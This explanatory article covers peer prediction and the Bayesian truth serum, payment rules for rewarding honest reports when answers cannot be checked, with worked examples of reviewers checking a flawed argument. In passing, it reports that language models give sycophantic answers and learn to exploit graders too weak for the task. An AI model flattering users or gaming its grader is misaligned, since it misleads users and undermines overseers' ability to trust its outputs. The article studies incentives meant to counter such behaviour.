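# Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum: rewarding honest reports from AI systems when the truth cannot be checked

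## Rewarding reports that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for obtaining honest reports when nobody can check them against the correct answer. Each rule pays an agent, human or machine, according to how its report relates to other agents' reports on the same question. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) named the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, with product raters and academic referees in mind. In the same year, Drazen Prelec published a closely related method, the Bayesian truth serum, for subjective survey data. AI researchers took up both ideas from about 2023, because language models produce many answers that their developers want to reward for honesty but cannot grade.

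When the correct answer eventually becomes known, we can reward honest reports with an old method, the proper scoring rule. A forecaster states a probability, and after the event happens or doesn't, the rule computes a reward from the forecast and the outcome. The expected reward is highest when the forecaster states its real belief, so nobody has to trust the forecaster. But the rule requires the ground truth, meaning the correct answer against which to score the report. A report is unverifiable if no ground truth will be available when the reward must be given.

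Miller and colleagues list four reasons why a report may be impossible to check. There may be no objective outcome, as with the "quality" of a product. The outcome may be known only to private parties, or it may arrive too late to motivate anyone. It may also depend on the report itself, as when a member of an admissions committee who holds a veto can always make the outcome agree with a negative rating. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 payment rules, adds a case in which the event would cancel the payment. If a firm pays an adviser at the end of the quarter for estimating its risk of bankruptcy, the adviser does best to report zero risk, because the firm won't pay the fee if it goes bankrupt.

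Long mathematical proofs written by AI systems illustrate the problem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 preprints that an unreleased model had written. About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Those results have a ground truth about logical validity, but human readers have to check the others for gaps, which is slow. OpenAI withdrew three preprints the next day over a sign error and revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* recounts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presented attempts at ten research-level problems in February, acknowledged that correctness there "is hard to establish without expert review".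 Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes a further difficulty, which is that the crucial mistake in a model's proof is sometimes deep inside a tedious calculation.

A model's own belief is even harder to check, because no proof assistant can confirm what a model believes. Developers have reason to want to know it, because models are prone to sycophancy, which means giving the answer the user seems to want instead of the one the model's own knowledge supports. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, attribute much of this to training on human ratings, since raters often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

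Hiring a grader, the obvious remedy, has two weaknesses. First, models learn to exploit a grader who is too weak for the task, which is why Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) turn to peer prediction in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Second, the grader's verdict is itself a report, so the grader also needs an incentive to be honest. Miller and colleagues make this objection to websites that let users rate other users' ratings, which they say only moves the problem up one level.

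### Proper scoring rules

The rules for the checkable case are worth having in full, because peer prediction borrows them. Let p be the forecaster's real belief that an event will happen and q the probability it states. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, in the form that Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, use, pays 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. The logarithmic rule pays ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. One line for each shows that honesty is optimal:

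If an AI system believes that an event has probability p and reports q, its expected reward under the quadratic scoring rule is 1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)², which is largest at q = p.

Under the logarithmic rule, the expected reward is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is (p − q) / [q(1 − q)], which is positive when q < p and negative when q > p, so the maximum is again at q = p.

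A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.6 probability and reports 0.6 expects a score of 0.76 under the quadratic rule. Reporting 1 or 0.2 instead lowers the expected score to 0.60. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who reports 1 and is wrong loses an infinite amount, which makes the rule awkward when scores are paid in money.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition. A scoring rule is proper if no other forecast has a higher expected reward than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. Misreporting lowers the forecaster's expected reward by an amount that measures the distance between the stated and the real belief. This amount is the squared distance for the Brier score, which dates from 1950, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one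 probability distribution is from another) for the logarithmic score, which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, but most of the more recent literature reverses the sign, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

Some payment rules look sensible but don't make honesty the best strategy. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability q for an event and is paid q if the event occurs and 1 − q if it doesn't. The expected payment is linear in q, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 does best by reporting 1. That report has an expected payment of 0.60, compared with 0.52 for reporting 0.6.

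Strictly proper scoring rules still reward honesty when checks are too expensive to run on every report. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change which report is best, and the probability of a check is such a constant. Lehmann gives the example of a payer who wants forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate. Honesty is optimal for all ten as long as there is a chance that someone will try to replicate at least one. So if experts can settle even a few of a model's proofs, random audits with a proper scoring rule are better than comparing reports with each other, which Lehmann advises against whenever the truth is available. Auditing less often weakens the incentive, though. With one audit in a hundred, a forecaster who believes 0.6 but reports 0.2 loses an expected 0.0016 instead of 0.16, unless the payer raises the stakes to match. This all assumes that the forecaster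 cares only about its expected reward and is not risk-averse. It also assumes that somebody can settle the audited case, whereas peer prediction is for questions that nobody can settle.

### Two reviewers and one argument

Suppose several reviewers, either people or language models, each read the same long argument and look for a flaw. One in five such arguments is flawed. A reviewer sees a flaw with probability 0.6 if the argument is flawed, and with probability 0.1 if it is sound, by misreading a valid step. What the reviewers see is independent given whether the argument is flawed. Nobody will ever establish whether it was.

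An agent's signal is the private information it holds on a question. Here a reviewer's signal is either "flaw" or "no flaw". A reviewer sees a flaw with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. (This equals the share of flawed arguments only by coincidence; four in ten of the flaws that reviewers see are not real.) By Bayes' rule, a reviewer who has seen a flaw believes the argument is flawed with probability 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, and therefore expects a given peer to have seen one with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4. By the same steps, a reviewer who has seen no flaw believes the argument is flawed with probability 0.1 and expects a given peer to have seen a flaw with probability 0.15.

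| What the reviewer saw | How often | Belief that the argument is flawed | Belief that a peer saw a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| No flaw | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| (before reading) | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |

These calculations assume a common prior, a probability distribution over everyone's signals that all agents share before seeing their own. The Peer Truth Serum, a later mechanism for crowdsourcing, relies on this assumption, and *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) argues that it applies in many practical settings. Lehmann, however, points to published forecasting data in which respondents often start from very different priors. The assumption may be easiest to satisfy with samples from a single language model, which share a prior by construction, as Mytsyk and colleagues observe.

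The assumption that the reviewers are independent, given the state of the argument, is just as important. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption to rule out side information that agents could use to coordinate their reports. Two reviewers with the same training can both mistake the same harmless step for a flaw, and their agreement is then as much evidence of their shared training as of a flaw.

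The reviewers are playing a game, because each one's reward will depend on the others' reports. A strategy assigns a report to each signal a reviewer might receive. A set of strategies, one for each reviewer, is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if no reviewer, whatever its signal, can raise its expected reward by reporting something else while the others keep to their strategies. Each reviewer calculates its expected reward from its beliefs about the others' signals, given its own. In a truthful equilibrium, all the strategies are honest. This is a weaker guarantee than that of a proper scoring rule, which uses the ground truth to make honesty the best strategy whatever the other reviewers do. Here, honesty is guaranteed to be best only if the others are honest too.

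Theorists usually ask for a strict equilibrium, in which any departure from the equilibrium strategy lowers the expected payoff. They do so because honesty is an equilibrium even under a flat fee, but so is every other strategy, and a reviewer who finds reading tiresome loses nothing by writing "no flaw" without reading. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, give a multiple-choice version, in which always ticking the first box is easier than working out the answers.

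A strict truthful equilibrium is possible only if different signals lead a reviewer to different beliefs about a peer's signal, a condition Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. The example meets this condition because the two figures are 0.4 and 0.15. If reviewers saw flaws in sound arguments as often as in flawed ones, the figures would be equal, and comparing a report with a peer's could not distinguish an honest report from an invented one. Miller and colleagues prove that such exact ties occur only for a negligible set of probabilities. But if the figures are nearly equal, the incentive to report honestly is close to zero.

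Some such condition is unavoidable. Waggoner and Chen prove that no mechanism without verification can guarantee a strict truthful equilibrium however information is spread among the agents. In their proof, one agent can distinguish situations that look identical to its peer, so the mechanism cannot use the peer's report to tell whether the better-informed agent has used what it knows.

### Why paying for agreement fails

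The simplest way to use a peer is to reward both agents when their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built an online game on this principle in 2004. Two players see the same picture and score by typing the same word. The game collected labels for more than a hundred million images, but the labels tend to be obvious. In Lehmann's example, a player recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx" because he doubts that a stranger will recognise the species.

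With the two reviewers, the damage is worse than a loss of detail. Suppose each is paid 1 if their reports match and 0 if not, and that the peer is honest. A reviewer who has seen a flaw expects the peer to report one with probability 0.4, so reporting the flaw earns 0.4 on average and denying it earns 0.6. The payment therefore favours calling the argument sound even though this reviewer thinks it is more likely flawed. A reviewer who has seen no flaw earns 0.85 on average by saying so and 0.15 by inventing one. So a reviewer with an honest peer earns most by reporting "no flaw" whatever they saw, which does not require reading the argument. Always reporting "no flaw" matches an honest peer 80% of the time, compared with 76% for reading carefully and reporting faithfully.

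Once the peer reasons the same way, both always report "no flaw" and collect the full payment, and their reports contain no information. Waggoner and Chen show that this is a general tendency, because payments for agreement have a strict equilibrium in which players answer from their common knowledge, meaning what all of them know, know that the others know, and so on. The two reviewers' only common knowledge is the prior, which favours "no flaw".

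Players can also misreport an answer they know for certain. Waggoner and Chen construct a game in which the correct answer is "star" in one state of the world, with probability 0.40, and "triangle" in two others, with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. The first player can tell only whether the "star" state holds, and so always knows the answer. The second can tell only whether the 0.25 state holds, and if it doesn't, considers "star" slightly more likely, at 0.53 to 0.47. When the answer is "triangle", the first player believes with probability 0.58 that the second is unsure and will say "star", and so says "star" too. The second player expects this and says "star" even in the 0.25 state, where both players know the answer is "triangle".

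Agreement payments do no harm when the honest answer is also the one a peer will probably give. If between 40% and 90% of arguments were flawed, and the reviewers were as good as before, each reviewer would think it more likely than not that a peer had seen the same thing, whether that was a flaw or no flaw, and honest reporting would be an equilibrium. The payments discourage honest reports when a finding is rare, and a reader who hires reviewers to look for flaws is mostly paying for rare findings. Miller and colleagues describe the same effect among buyers rating a seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, and so does not report the bad experience if the reward is for matching.

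Rewarding agreement has returned in the training of language models. Mytsyk and colleagues cite test-time reinforcement learning, a 2025 method that samples many answers from a model and rewards those that match the majority. It has improved accuracy on reasoning problems, as one would expect when the majority is usually right, but when most of the samples share a misconception, the reward reinforces it.

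If a rule pays the same for every match, a reviewer who saw a flaw does better to report "no flaw", because that is still the more likely report from a peer. Suppose the reviewer initially put the chance that a peer would see a flaw at 0.2. Seeing a flaw raises that estimate to 0.4, while seeing none lowers it to 0.15, so "no flaw" remains the more likely peer report in both cases. A better rule has to use this change in belief. Miller and colleagues do so by applying a proper scoring rule to the belief about the peer that each report implies.

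## Peer prediction when the designer knows the prior

In Miller and colleagues' method, a reviewer reports only what it saw, "flaw" or "no flaw". Taking this report as honest, the designer uses Bayes' rule to forecast the probability that a peer will report a flaw. In the example, the forecast is 0.4 if the reviewer reports "flaw" and 0.15 if it reports "no flaw". The designer then scores the forecast against the peer's actual report with a strictly proper scoring rule, and the reviewer receives the score. The reviewer never has to state or calculate a probability.

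Write g(b | s) for the probability that a peer's signal is b when the agent's own signal is s. If the agent reports a and the peer reports b, the agent receives

R(b | a) = the score of the forecast g(· | a) when the outcome is b,

which under the logarithmic rule is ln g(b | a).

To prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, suppose the peer is honest. An agent with signal s that reports a then has an expected score equal to the sum over b of g(b | s) R(b | a), the same as a forecaster who believes g(· | s) and states g(· | a). Because the rule is strictly proper, that score is highest only if the two distributions are identical. By stochastic relevance, different signals imply different forecasts, so the two distributions are identical only if a = s. The same holds for every agent, so honest reporting by all of them is a strict equilibrium.

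For the two reviewers, the logarithmic rule gives these payments:

| Report | Payment if the peer reports "flaw" | Payment if the peer reports "no flaw" | Expected by a reviewer who saw a flaw | Expected by a reviewer who saw none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flaw" | −0.916 | −0.511 | −0.673 | −0.572 |
| "No flaw" | −1.897 | −0.163 | −0.856 | −0.423 |

A reviewer who saw a flaw expects a score of 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6 = −0.673 for reporting it and 0.4 ln 0.15 + 0.6 ln 0.85 = −0.856 for denying it. A reviewer who saw no flaw expects 0.15 ln 0.15 + 0.85 ln 0.85 = −0.423 for reporting none and 0.15 ln 0.4 + 0.85 ln 0.6 = −0.572 for reporting one.

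A reviewer who reports a flaw earns more when the peer disagrees (−0.511) than when the peer agrees (−0.916), because the forecast after such a report still puts "no flaw" at 0.6. The incentive comes from comparing the reviewer's two possible reports. Reporting a flaw earns 0.981 more than reporting none if the peer reports a flaw, and 0.348 less if the peer reports none. Reporting a flaw is therefore better whenever the reviewer puts the chance of a flaw report from the peer above 0.348 / (0.981 + 0.348) = 0.262. This threshold lies between the reviewer's beliefs after seeing no flaw (0.15) and after seeing one (0.4), so each reviewer does best to report what it saw. A flat payment for agreement made everyone say "no flaw" because its threshold is 0.5, above both beliefs.

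### Covering the cost of reading

Reading a long argument takes effort, and so far the payments only ensure that a reviewer who has read it reports honestly. A reviewer who reads the argument and reports honestly has an expected payment of −0.473, averaged over both signals. A reviewer who doesn't read it does best to report "no flaw", with an expected payment of −0.509. Reading therefore raises the expected payment by only 0.037.

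Miller and colleagues solve this by multiplying all payments by a constant, which leaves the best report unchanged. If a reviewer's effort costs c, the multiplier must exceed c divided by the value of reading. If the effort costs $10, the multiplier must exceed about 273. A large enough multiplier can also outweigh an outside incentive to give a particular report, such as a bribe from a vendor.

Logarithmic scores are always negative here, so the designer has to add a constant to persuade anyone to take part. Adding $139 gives a reviewer who reads and reports honestly $10 on average, just enough to cover the effort. But a reviewer who honestly reports "no flaw" and is paired with a peer who reports a flaw would then owe $379. If no payment may be negative, the constant has to be $518, and the average payment for $10 of work rises to $389.

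Jurca and Faltings, in *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, replace the scoring-rule formula with a linear program that finds the smallest budget under which honest reporting is still an equilibrium and covers its cost. They put the saving at up to a factor of ten. With two possible reports, the solution can be to pay only for agreement, and to pay more when the matching reports are the rarer kind. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give the example of customers rating a plumber who probably does good work. A customer receives $2.62 for a bad rating that matches another customer's and $1.54 for a good rating that matches, which makes honesty worth $1 more than lying whatever the customer experienced.

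For the two reviewers, the cheapest non-negative payments are $200 each if both report a flaw, $50 each if both report none, and nothing if they differ. A reviewer who reads and reports honestly expects to earn $50, while one who gives the same answer every time without reading expects $40. The $10 difference exactly covers the effort of reading, which leaves no margin for error by the designer.

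### What the designer and the reviewers must know

The designer needs to know the share of flawed arguments, how often reviewers catch a flaw and how often they imagine one. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating such figures from past ratings. For example, a website could group its products by their percentage of favourable ratings and count the products in each group. This works only if the past ratings were honest, and it doesn't help with a new kind of question. Lu, Xu and colleagues, in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, report that researchers have seen the need to know the prior as "a major impediment" to using peer prediction in practice. They have a language model supply the forecast instead. The Bayesian truth serum also removes the need to know the prior, but by a different method.

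Reviewers don't need to follow the mathematics, but they have to trust the designer's calculation and care about their expected payment. Risk-averse reviewers may prefer a safe report to an honest one. Miller and colleagues propose paying them in lottery tickets, so that a better score gives a higher chance of a fixed prize, or averaging the score over several peers to reduce the role of luck.

Applying these mechanisms to a language model also assumes that the model responds to expected payment. Mytsyk and colleagues, who use the Bayesian truth serum, treat each sampled answer as coming from an agent that holds beliefs about the other answers and tries to maximise its score. In support, they cite evidence that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can learn to do Bayesian inference. That evidence is about a model's ability to update its beliefs and doesn't show what the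 model is trying to achieve.

The proof also assumes that a reviewer has no information about its peer beyond its own signal. Miller and colleagues discuss an economist on an interdisciplinary panel who can also guess how computer scientists will rate a proposal. If the panel asks only for her own rating, she may move it towards theirs. They compare her to the "yes man" in Canice Prendergast's 1993 model, an employee whose report partly reflects what he knows of the boss's opinion. They suggest asking separately about everything that would help to predict the peer, which is practical when there are a few known dimensions, such as a restaurant's food and service.

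This problem can reward a reviewer for reporting something it doesn't believe. Suppose a reviewer has checked a suspicious step and knows that it is sound, but also knows that three in ten reviewers will mistake it for a flaw. Since 0.3 is above the threshold of 0.262, this reviewer earns more by reporting a flaw.

### When the prior is wrong

Suppose the designer believes that 60% of arguments are flawed, while the reviewers correctly believe that 20% are. All the other figures stay the same. The designer converts a report of "flaw" into a forecast of 0.55 and "no flaw" into one of 0.30. A reviewer who saw a flaw still expects a peer to report one with probability 0.4. Its expected score is therefore 0.4 ln 0.55 + 0.6 ln 0.45 = −0.718 for reporting "flaw" and 0.4 ln 0.30 + 0.6 ln 0.70 = −0.696 for reporting "no flaw". The false report scores higher because 0.30 is closer than 0.55 to the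 reviewer's belief of 0.4. A reviewer who saw no flaw also does best to report "no flaw", so the designer receives no reports of flaws.

Only a large error in the designer's prior would reverse the incentive to be honest in this example. With the logarithmic rule, a reviewer who has read the argument does best by being honest as long as the designer's estimate of the share of flawed arguments is between about 4% and 54%. A smaller error can make the incentive to read too weak. A designer who believed the share was 30% would multiply the scores by 194, expecting to make reading worth $10. But reading would be worth only $4.84 to reviewers who know the share is 20%, so they would stop reading.

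In Jurca and Faltings's example, a much smaller error is enough to make lying more profitable than honesty. Buyers rate a product that the designer thinks is good with probability 0.80. The designer pays 0.083 for a matching favourable report and 0.15 for a matching unfavourable one, in units of the product's price. Buyers can also gain up to 0.05 from outside the scheme by lying. A buyer who puts the probability at 0.82 and has a bad experience expects 0.087 for a false favourable report and 0.082 for an honest one. The 0.087 includes the outside gain, without which lying would earn only 0.037. The small error matters because the designer chose the lowest payments that offset the outside gain and left no margin.

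Miller and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for their priors when the designer's may be wrong. Jurca and Faltings show how a buyer can exploit this. After a bad experience, the buyer can claim to have believed beforehand that the product was good with probability only 0.11. The designer then recalculates the payments using that prior, and a favourable report earns this buyer 0.126 on average even without the outside gain, compared with 0.088 for being honest about both the prior and the experience. This works because different pairs of prior and report lead to the same final belief, so the buyer can choose the pair that pays best. Miller and colleagues recommend collecting the priors before anyone has seen the product, which prevents this manipulation, but Jurca and Faltings object that doing so delays the purchase, needs an intermediary and adds to the work of reporting.

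They prefer payments that make honest reporting the best strategy for a range of priors. In 2,000 randomly generated problems, tolerating differences of up to ten percentage points in the prior raised the average cost about tenfold.

More recent work shows how much error in the designer's probabilities a given set of payments can tolerate. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, require honest reports to earn more than their cost by a margin δ, and dishonest or lazy ones to fall short of their limits by the same margin. If κ is the largest payment or penalty, honesty remains the best strategy if the designer's probabilities for the peer's report are off by no more than δ / 2κ. The largest payment matters because an error in a probability changes the expected payment by at most the error times the payment attached to it. Raising all payments together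 therefore doesn't give unlimited protection, and they prove that δ / 2κ can never exceed one half. For small errors, the extra cost of this protection is roughly proportional to the error tolerated.

Han and colleagues illustrate this with two people labelling pictures as cats or tigers, both equally common. Each labeller is right 90% of the time, and looking at a picture costs 0.1. The cheapest scheme pays 5/32 for agreement and charges 5/32 for disagreement. If the labellers are right only 80% of the time, an honest labeller expects to earn about 0.056, which doesn't cover the cost of looking. Payments of 1 and −1 work until accuracy falls to about 66%, but they cost more than six times as much on average. Han and colleagues describe the extra expense as insurance.

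The idea of building in margins came from *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024), which studies people paid to verify computations on a blockchain. Almost nobody cheats on a system with good verifiers, so the verifiers almost never have anything to report. The logarithmic score is a poor choice when one report is this rare, because its magnitude grows without limit as a forecast approaches zero. Nobody can estimate such a small probability accurately, and a small error in the forecast would cause a large error in the payment. The same problem could arise with reviewers of arguments that are almost all sound.

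A designer can also learn the prior over many rounds, narrowing the margin as reports accumulate. Han and colleagues propose an algorithm for this. For a limited number of tasks at the start, it pays agents by comparing their reports with the correct answers, because its first estimates require honest data. An AI developer would have to choose starting tasks that experts can settle, and reviewers would have to perform about as well on them as on the arguments that nobody can check.

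### Other equilibria

Even when the designer knows the prior perfectly, the proof doesn't show that honesty is the only equilibrium or the one that pays most. For instance, it is also an equilibrium for both reviewers to always say "no flaw", and this pays them both more than honesty does. Jurca and Faltings cite their earlier result that any such scheme with two possible reports and a single peer has several equilibria, at least one of which is dishonest and pays more than the truthful one.

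Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude. They point out that with at least three raters, the designer can make the payments add up to zero by charging each rater the amount paid to another whose score the first cannot influence. The raters then cannot all earn more by colluding, but they can all save effort by not reading the argument.

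## The Bayesian truth serum and its variants

Miller and colleagues' payments depend on a forecast that the designer calculates, so a wrong estimate of the prior can make lying pay more than honesty. In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in *Science* in 2004, the respondents make the forecasts. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. The designer rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

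Let x̄ₖ be the share of respondents who give answer k. Let ȳₖ be the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share, which is the number whose logarithm equals the average logarithm of the predictions. A respondent who gives answer k and predicts the shares y₁, y₂ and so on receives

information score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

prediction score = the sum over all answers j of x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

total score = information score + α × prediction score, where α is a positive weight.

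The information score is positive if answer k is more common than the group predicted and negative if less common. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. It is a logarithmic scoring rule with the group's answers in place of the ground truth, so a respondent does best by reporting the shares it really expects. Goel (2023) notes in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* that the prediction score exists only to obtain the honest predictions needed to calculate the information score.

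In a large group, one respondent's answer hardly changes the shares, so it affects only that respondent's information score. The prediction affects only the prediction score. Honesty is therefore best for any positive α. The weight α does affect the designer's costs. If α is 1, respondents' scores add up to zero whatever they report, as Mytsyk and colleagues note.

### Why an honest answer should be surprisingly common

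Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the idea with a survey that asks whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. Those who have done so tend to think the practice is more common than others do. They therefore expect the average prediction of how common it is to be too low, because it includes predictions from people who haven't exaggerated. By the same reasoning, people who have never exaggerated expect the average prediction to underestimate the number of honest taxpayers. Each respondent expects their own true answer to be surprisingly common, even if they believe they are in the minority.

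The same happens with the reviewers who look for a flaw in an argument. A reviewer who has seen a flaw expects 40% of the group to report one. It expects those 40% to predict that 40% will report a flaw, and the other 60% to predict 15%, for an average prediction of 25%. It therefore expects "flaw" to be more common than predicted (40% against 25%) and "no flaw" to be less common (60% against 75%). A reviewer who has seen no flaw expects 85% of the group to report none, and expects the average prediction for "no flaw" to be about 81%.

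The Bayesian truth serum only works if people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which students said whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be. Psychologists first called this a "false consensus" and considered it an egocentric error, but Robyn Dawes argued around 1990 that it is rational to learn from a sample of one. The serum depends on the correlation between people's own answers and their estimates of others' answers. It would work equally well if people gave their own opinion slightly too much weight, as long as everyone knew that they did.

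### The scores in a large group

If the argument is flawed, 60% of a large group of honest reviewers report a flaw and predict a share of 0.40, while the other 40% report none and predict 0.15. The geometric mean of the predictions for "flaw" is exp(0.6 ln 0.40 + 0.4 ln 0.15) = 0.270, so reporting a flaw scores ln(0.60 / 0.270) = 0.798. The other scores follow in the same way:

| The argument is | Share reporting "flaw" | Mean prediction for "flaw" | Score for "flaw" | Mean prediction for "no flaw" | Score for "no flaw" |
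|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 0.60 | 0.270 | 0.798 | 0.690 | −0.545 |
| Sound | 0.10 | 0.165 | −0.504 | 0.821 | 0.092 |

A reviewer that has seen a flaw thinks the argument is flawed with probability 0.6. Its expected score is 0.6 × 0.798 − 0.4 × 0.504 = 0.277 for reporting the flaw and −0.6 × 0.545 + 0.4 × 0.092 = −0.290 for denying it. A reviewer that has seen no flaw has an expected score of 0.028 for saying so and −0.373 for reporting one. The designer calculates the actual scores from the reports alone, without using any of the probabilities in the example.

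To see why this works in general, write P(k | j) for the probability that a respondent with signal j gives to a peer having signal k, and w for the state of the world. If signals are independent given the state, Bayes' rule implies that

P(k | w) / P(k | j) = P(w | j, k) / P(w | j).

The left side is the actual share of answer k divided by the share that a respondent with signal j predicted. The right side is the factor by which that respondent would raise its probability for the true state if it learned that one more person had signal k. The information score is the average logarithm of this factor over the group. If an argument is flawed, for example, a peer who saw a flaw would raise its probability that the argument is flawed from 0.6 to 0.9 on learning that another reviewer saw one, and a peer who saw none would raise it from 0.1 to 0.4. The average is 0.6 ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.4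 / 0.1) = 0.798, which matches the table.

So the information score is effectively a logarithmic scoring rule. It rewards a report for improving the peers' beliefs about the state, even though nobody observes the state or records those beliefs. If a respondent's signal is s and a peer's is j, the best belief about the state given both signals is P(w | j, s). Reporting k would lead the peer to believe P(w | j, k). Because the rule is strictly proper, the respondent maximizes their expected score by reporting k = s, whatever the peer's signal is.

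The serum also gives reviewers a stronger reason to read the argument. A reviewer who doesn't read it does best by reporting "no flaw" and predicting that 20% will report a flaw. With α = 1, reading raises the expected total score by 0.141, almost four times the 0.037 under Miller and colleagues' logarithmic payments. If reading costs $10, the designer has to multiply the scores by about 71 and add $10 to each payment. Because the scores add up to zero, the average payment is then $10, but an honest reviewer who misses a real flaw would owe about $66.

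### What the proof assumes

As before, honesty is an equilibrium, and the respondents must share a prior. Strictly, this means that everyone with the same opinion makes the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec concede that like-minded people's predictions vary considerably in practice, and that a prior, in the sense of a belief formed before consulting one's own opinion, "probably has little psychological reality".

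Signals must be independent given the state, but the state need not be related to the correct answer. In a survey of opinions, it can be the share of people who hold each opinion. The serum can therefore be used where there is no fact to discover, which was Prelec's original purpose. For the same reason, its guarantee covers what respondents privately think, not whether they are right.

The guarantee also fails for a respondent with side information. The earlier reviewer, who knows that three in ten peers will mistake a sound step for a flaw, is an example. If the others predict 40% or 15% as usual, the geometric mean of their predictions for "flaw" is 0.201. The reviewer would then score ln(0.30 / 0.201) = 0.399 for reporting a flaw it doesn't believe in, and −0.090 for telling the truth. A reviewer who understands its peers' mistakes better than they do can thus score higher by repeating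 them.

The assumption of a large group causes the most trouble in practice. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, a corrected version of their 2012 conference paper, Witkowski and Parkes (2014) give an example with three respondents where lying has a higher expected score than honesty. They use Prelec's version for finite groups, in which the designer compares a respondent with each of the others in turn, leaves both out of the averages, and smooths the shares so that none is zero. With three respondents, each average rests on a single report, so the smoothed share of an answer can only be 1/3 or 2/3. A respondent with a "high" signal expects a score of −0.450 for honesty and 0.298 for lying. The peer who agrees with this respondent predicted a share of 0.764, which is more than 2/3, so "high" counts as less common than predicted even when everyone reports it. With a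 very large group and the same beliefs, honesty would score 0.191 and lying −0.243.

Among three reviewers of an argument, the error goes the other way and makes "flaw" look surprisingly common whatever the third reviewer reports. If the third reviewer reports no flaw, the smoothed share for "flaw" is 1/3, but that reviewer predicted only 0.15. If the third reviewer reports a flaw, the share is 2/3 and the prediction is 0.40. A reviewer who has seen no flaw expects an information score of 0.755 per comparison for reporting one anyway and −0.295 for reporting honestly. With honest peers, "no flaw" scores better for this reviewer only when the group has at least 13 members. A designer can't look up such a minimum in advance, because it depends on the prior, which the serum was supposed to work without knowing.

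Extreme predictions are another problem. If a respondent predicts that nobody will give a certain answer and somebody does, the respondent's prediction score is minus infinity. That prediction also reduces the geometric mean of the predictions for that answer to zero, so the answer's information score is infinite. Anyone who uses the original formula has to forbid predictions of 0% and 100% or replace them with less extreme values.

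### A version for three respondents

Witkowski and Parkes's Robust Bayesian Truth Serum asks for the same answer and prediction but combines them differently. It works for any group of at least three, as long as there are only two possible answers. To score one reviewer, the designer picks two others, a reference and a peer. Let y be the reference's prediction of the share that will report a flaw, and let δ be the smaller of y and 1 − y. The designer then calculates a "shadow" forecast:

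y′ = y + δ if the reviewer reports "flaw", and y′ = y − δ if the reviewer reports "no flaw".

The reviewer's information score is the quadratic score of y′ against the peer's report. The reviewer also receives a quadratic score for their own prediction against the same report. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so the total is never negative or infinite.

Because the quadratic rule squares its penalty, someone who must choose between two forecasts will always choose the one closer to their belief. The method relies on this property, which the logarithmic rule lacks. If the reviewer could see the reference's prediction, which it can't, a prediction of 0.40 would tell it that the reference saw a flaw. The reviewer would then expect the peer to report a flaw with probability 0.55 if the reviewer had seen one itself, and 0.30 if it hadn't. If the prediction were 0.15, the two probabilities would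 be 0.30 and 0.124. The reference's prediction always lies strictly between the two probabilities, since it rests on one signal and the reviewer's belief would rest on two. A reviewer who has seen a flaw therefore wants the forecast to move up, and one who hasn't wants it to move down. Because the method moves the forecast the same distance in either direction, the honest report produces the forecast closer to the reviewer's belief.

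In the example, a prediction of 0.40 becomes 0.80 or 0, and a prediction of 0.15 becomes 0.30 or 0. A reviewer who saw a flaw expects an information score of 0.4 × 0.69 + 0.6 × 0.79 = 0.75 for reporting it and 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.60 for denying it. A reviewer who saw no flaw expects 0.85 for honesty and about 0.81 for inventing one. These figures hold with three reviewers, whereas the original serum would have encouraged all three to report a flaw.

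If no one is ever charged, the average payment has to be high. Reading the argument raises a reviewer's expected total score only from 1.64 to 1.68, so the designer has to multiply the scores by 250 to make reading worth $10. The average reviewer then receives $420. The designer could lower this by subtracting a constant from every payment, but some payments would again be negative.

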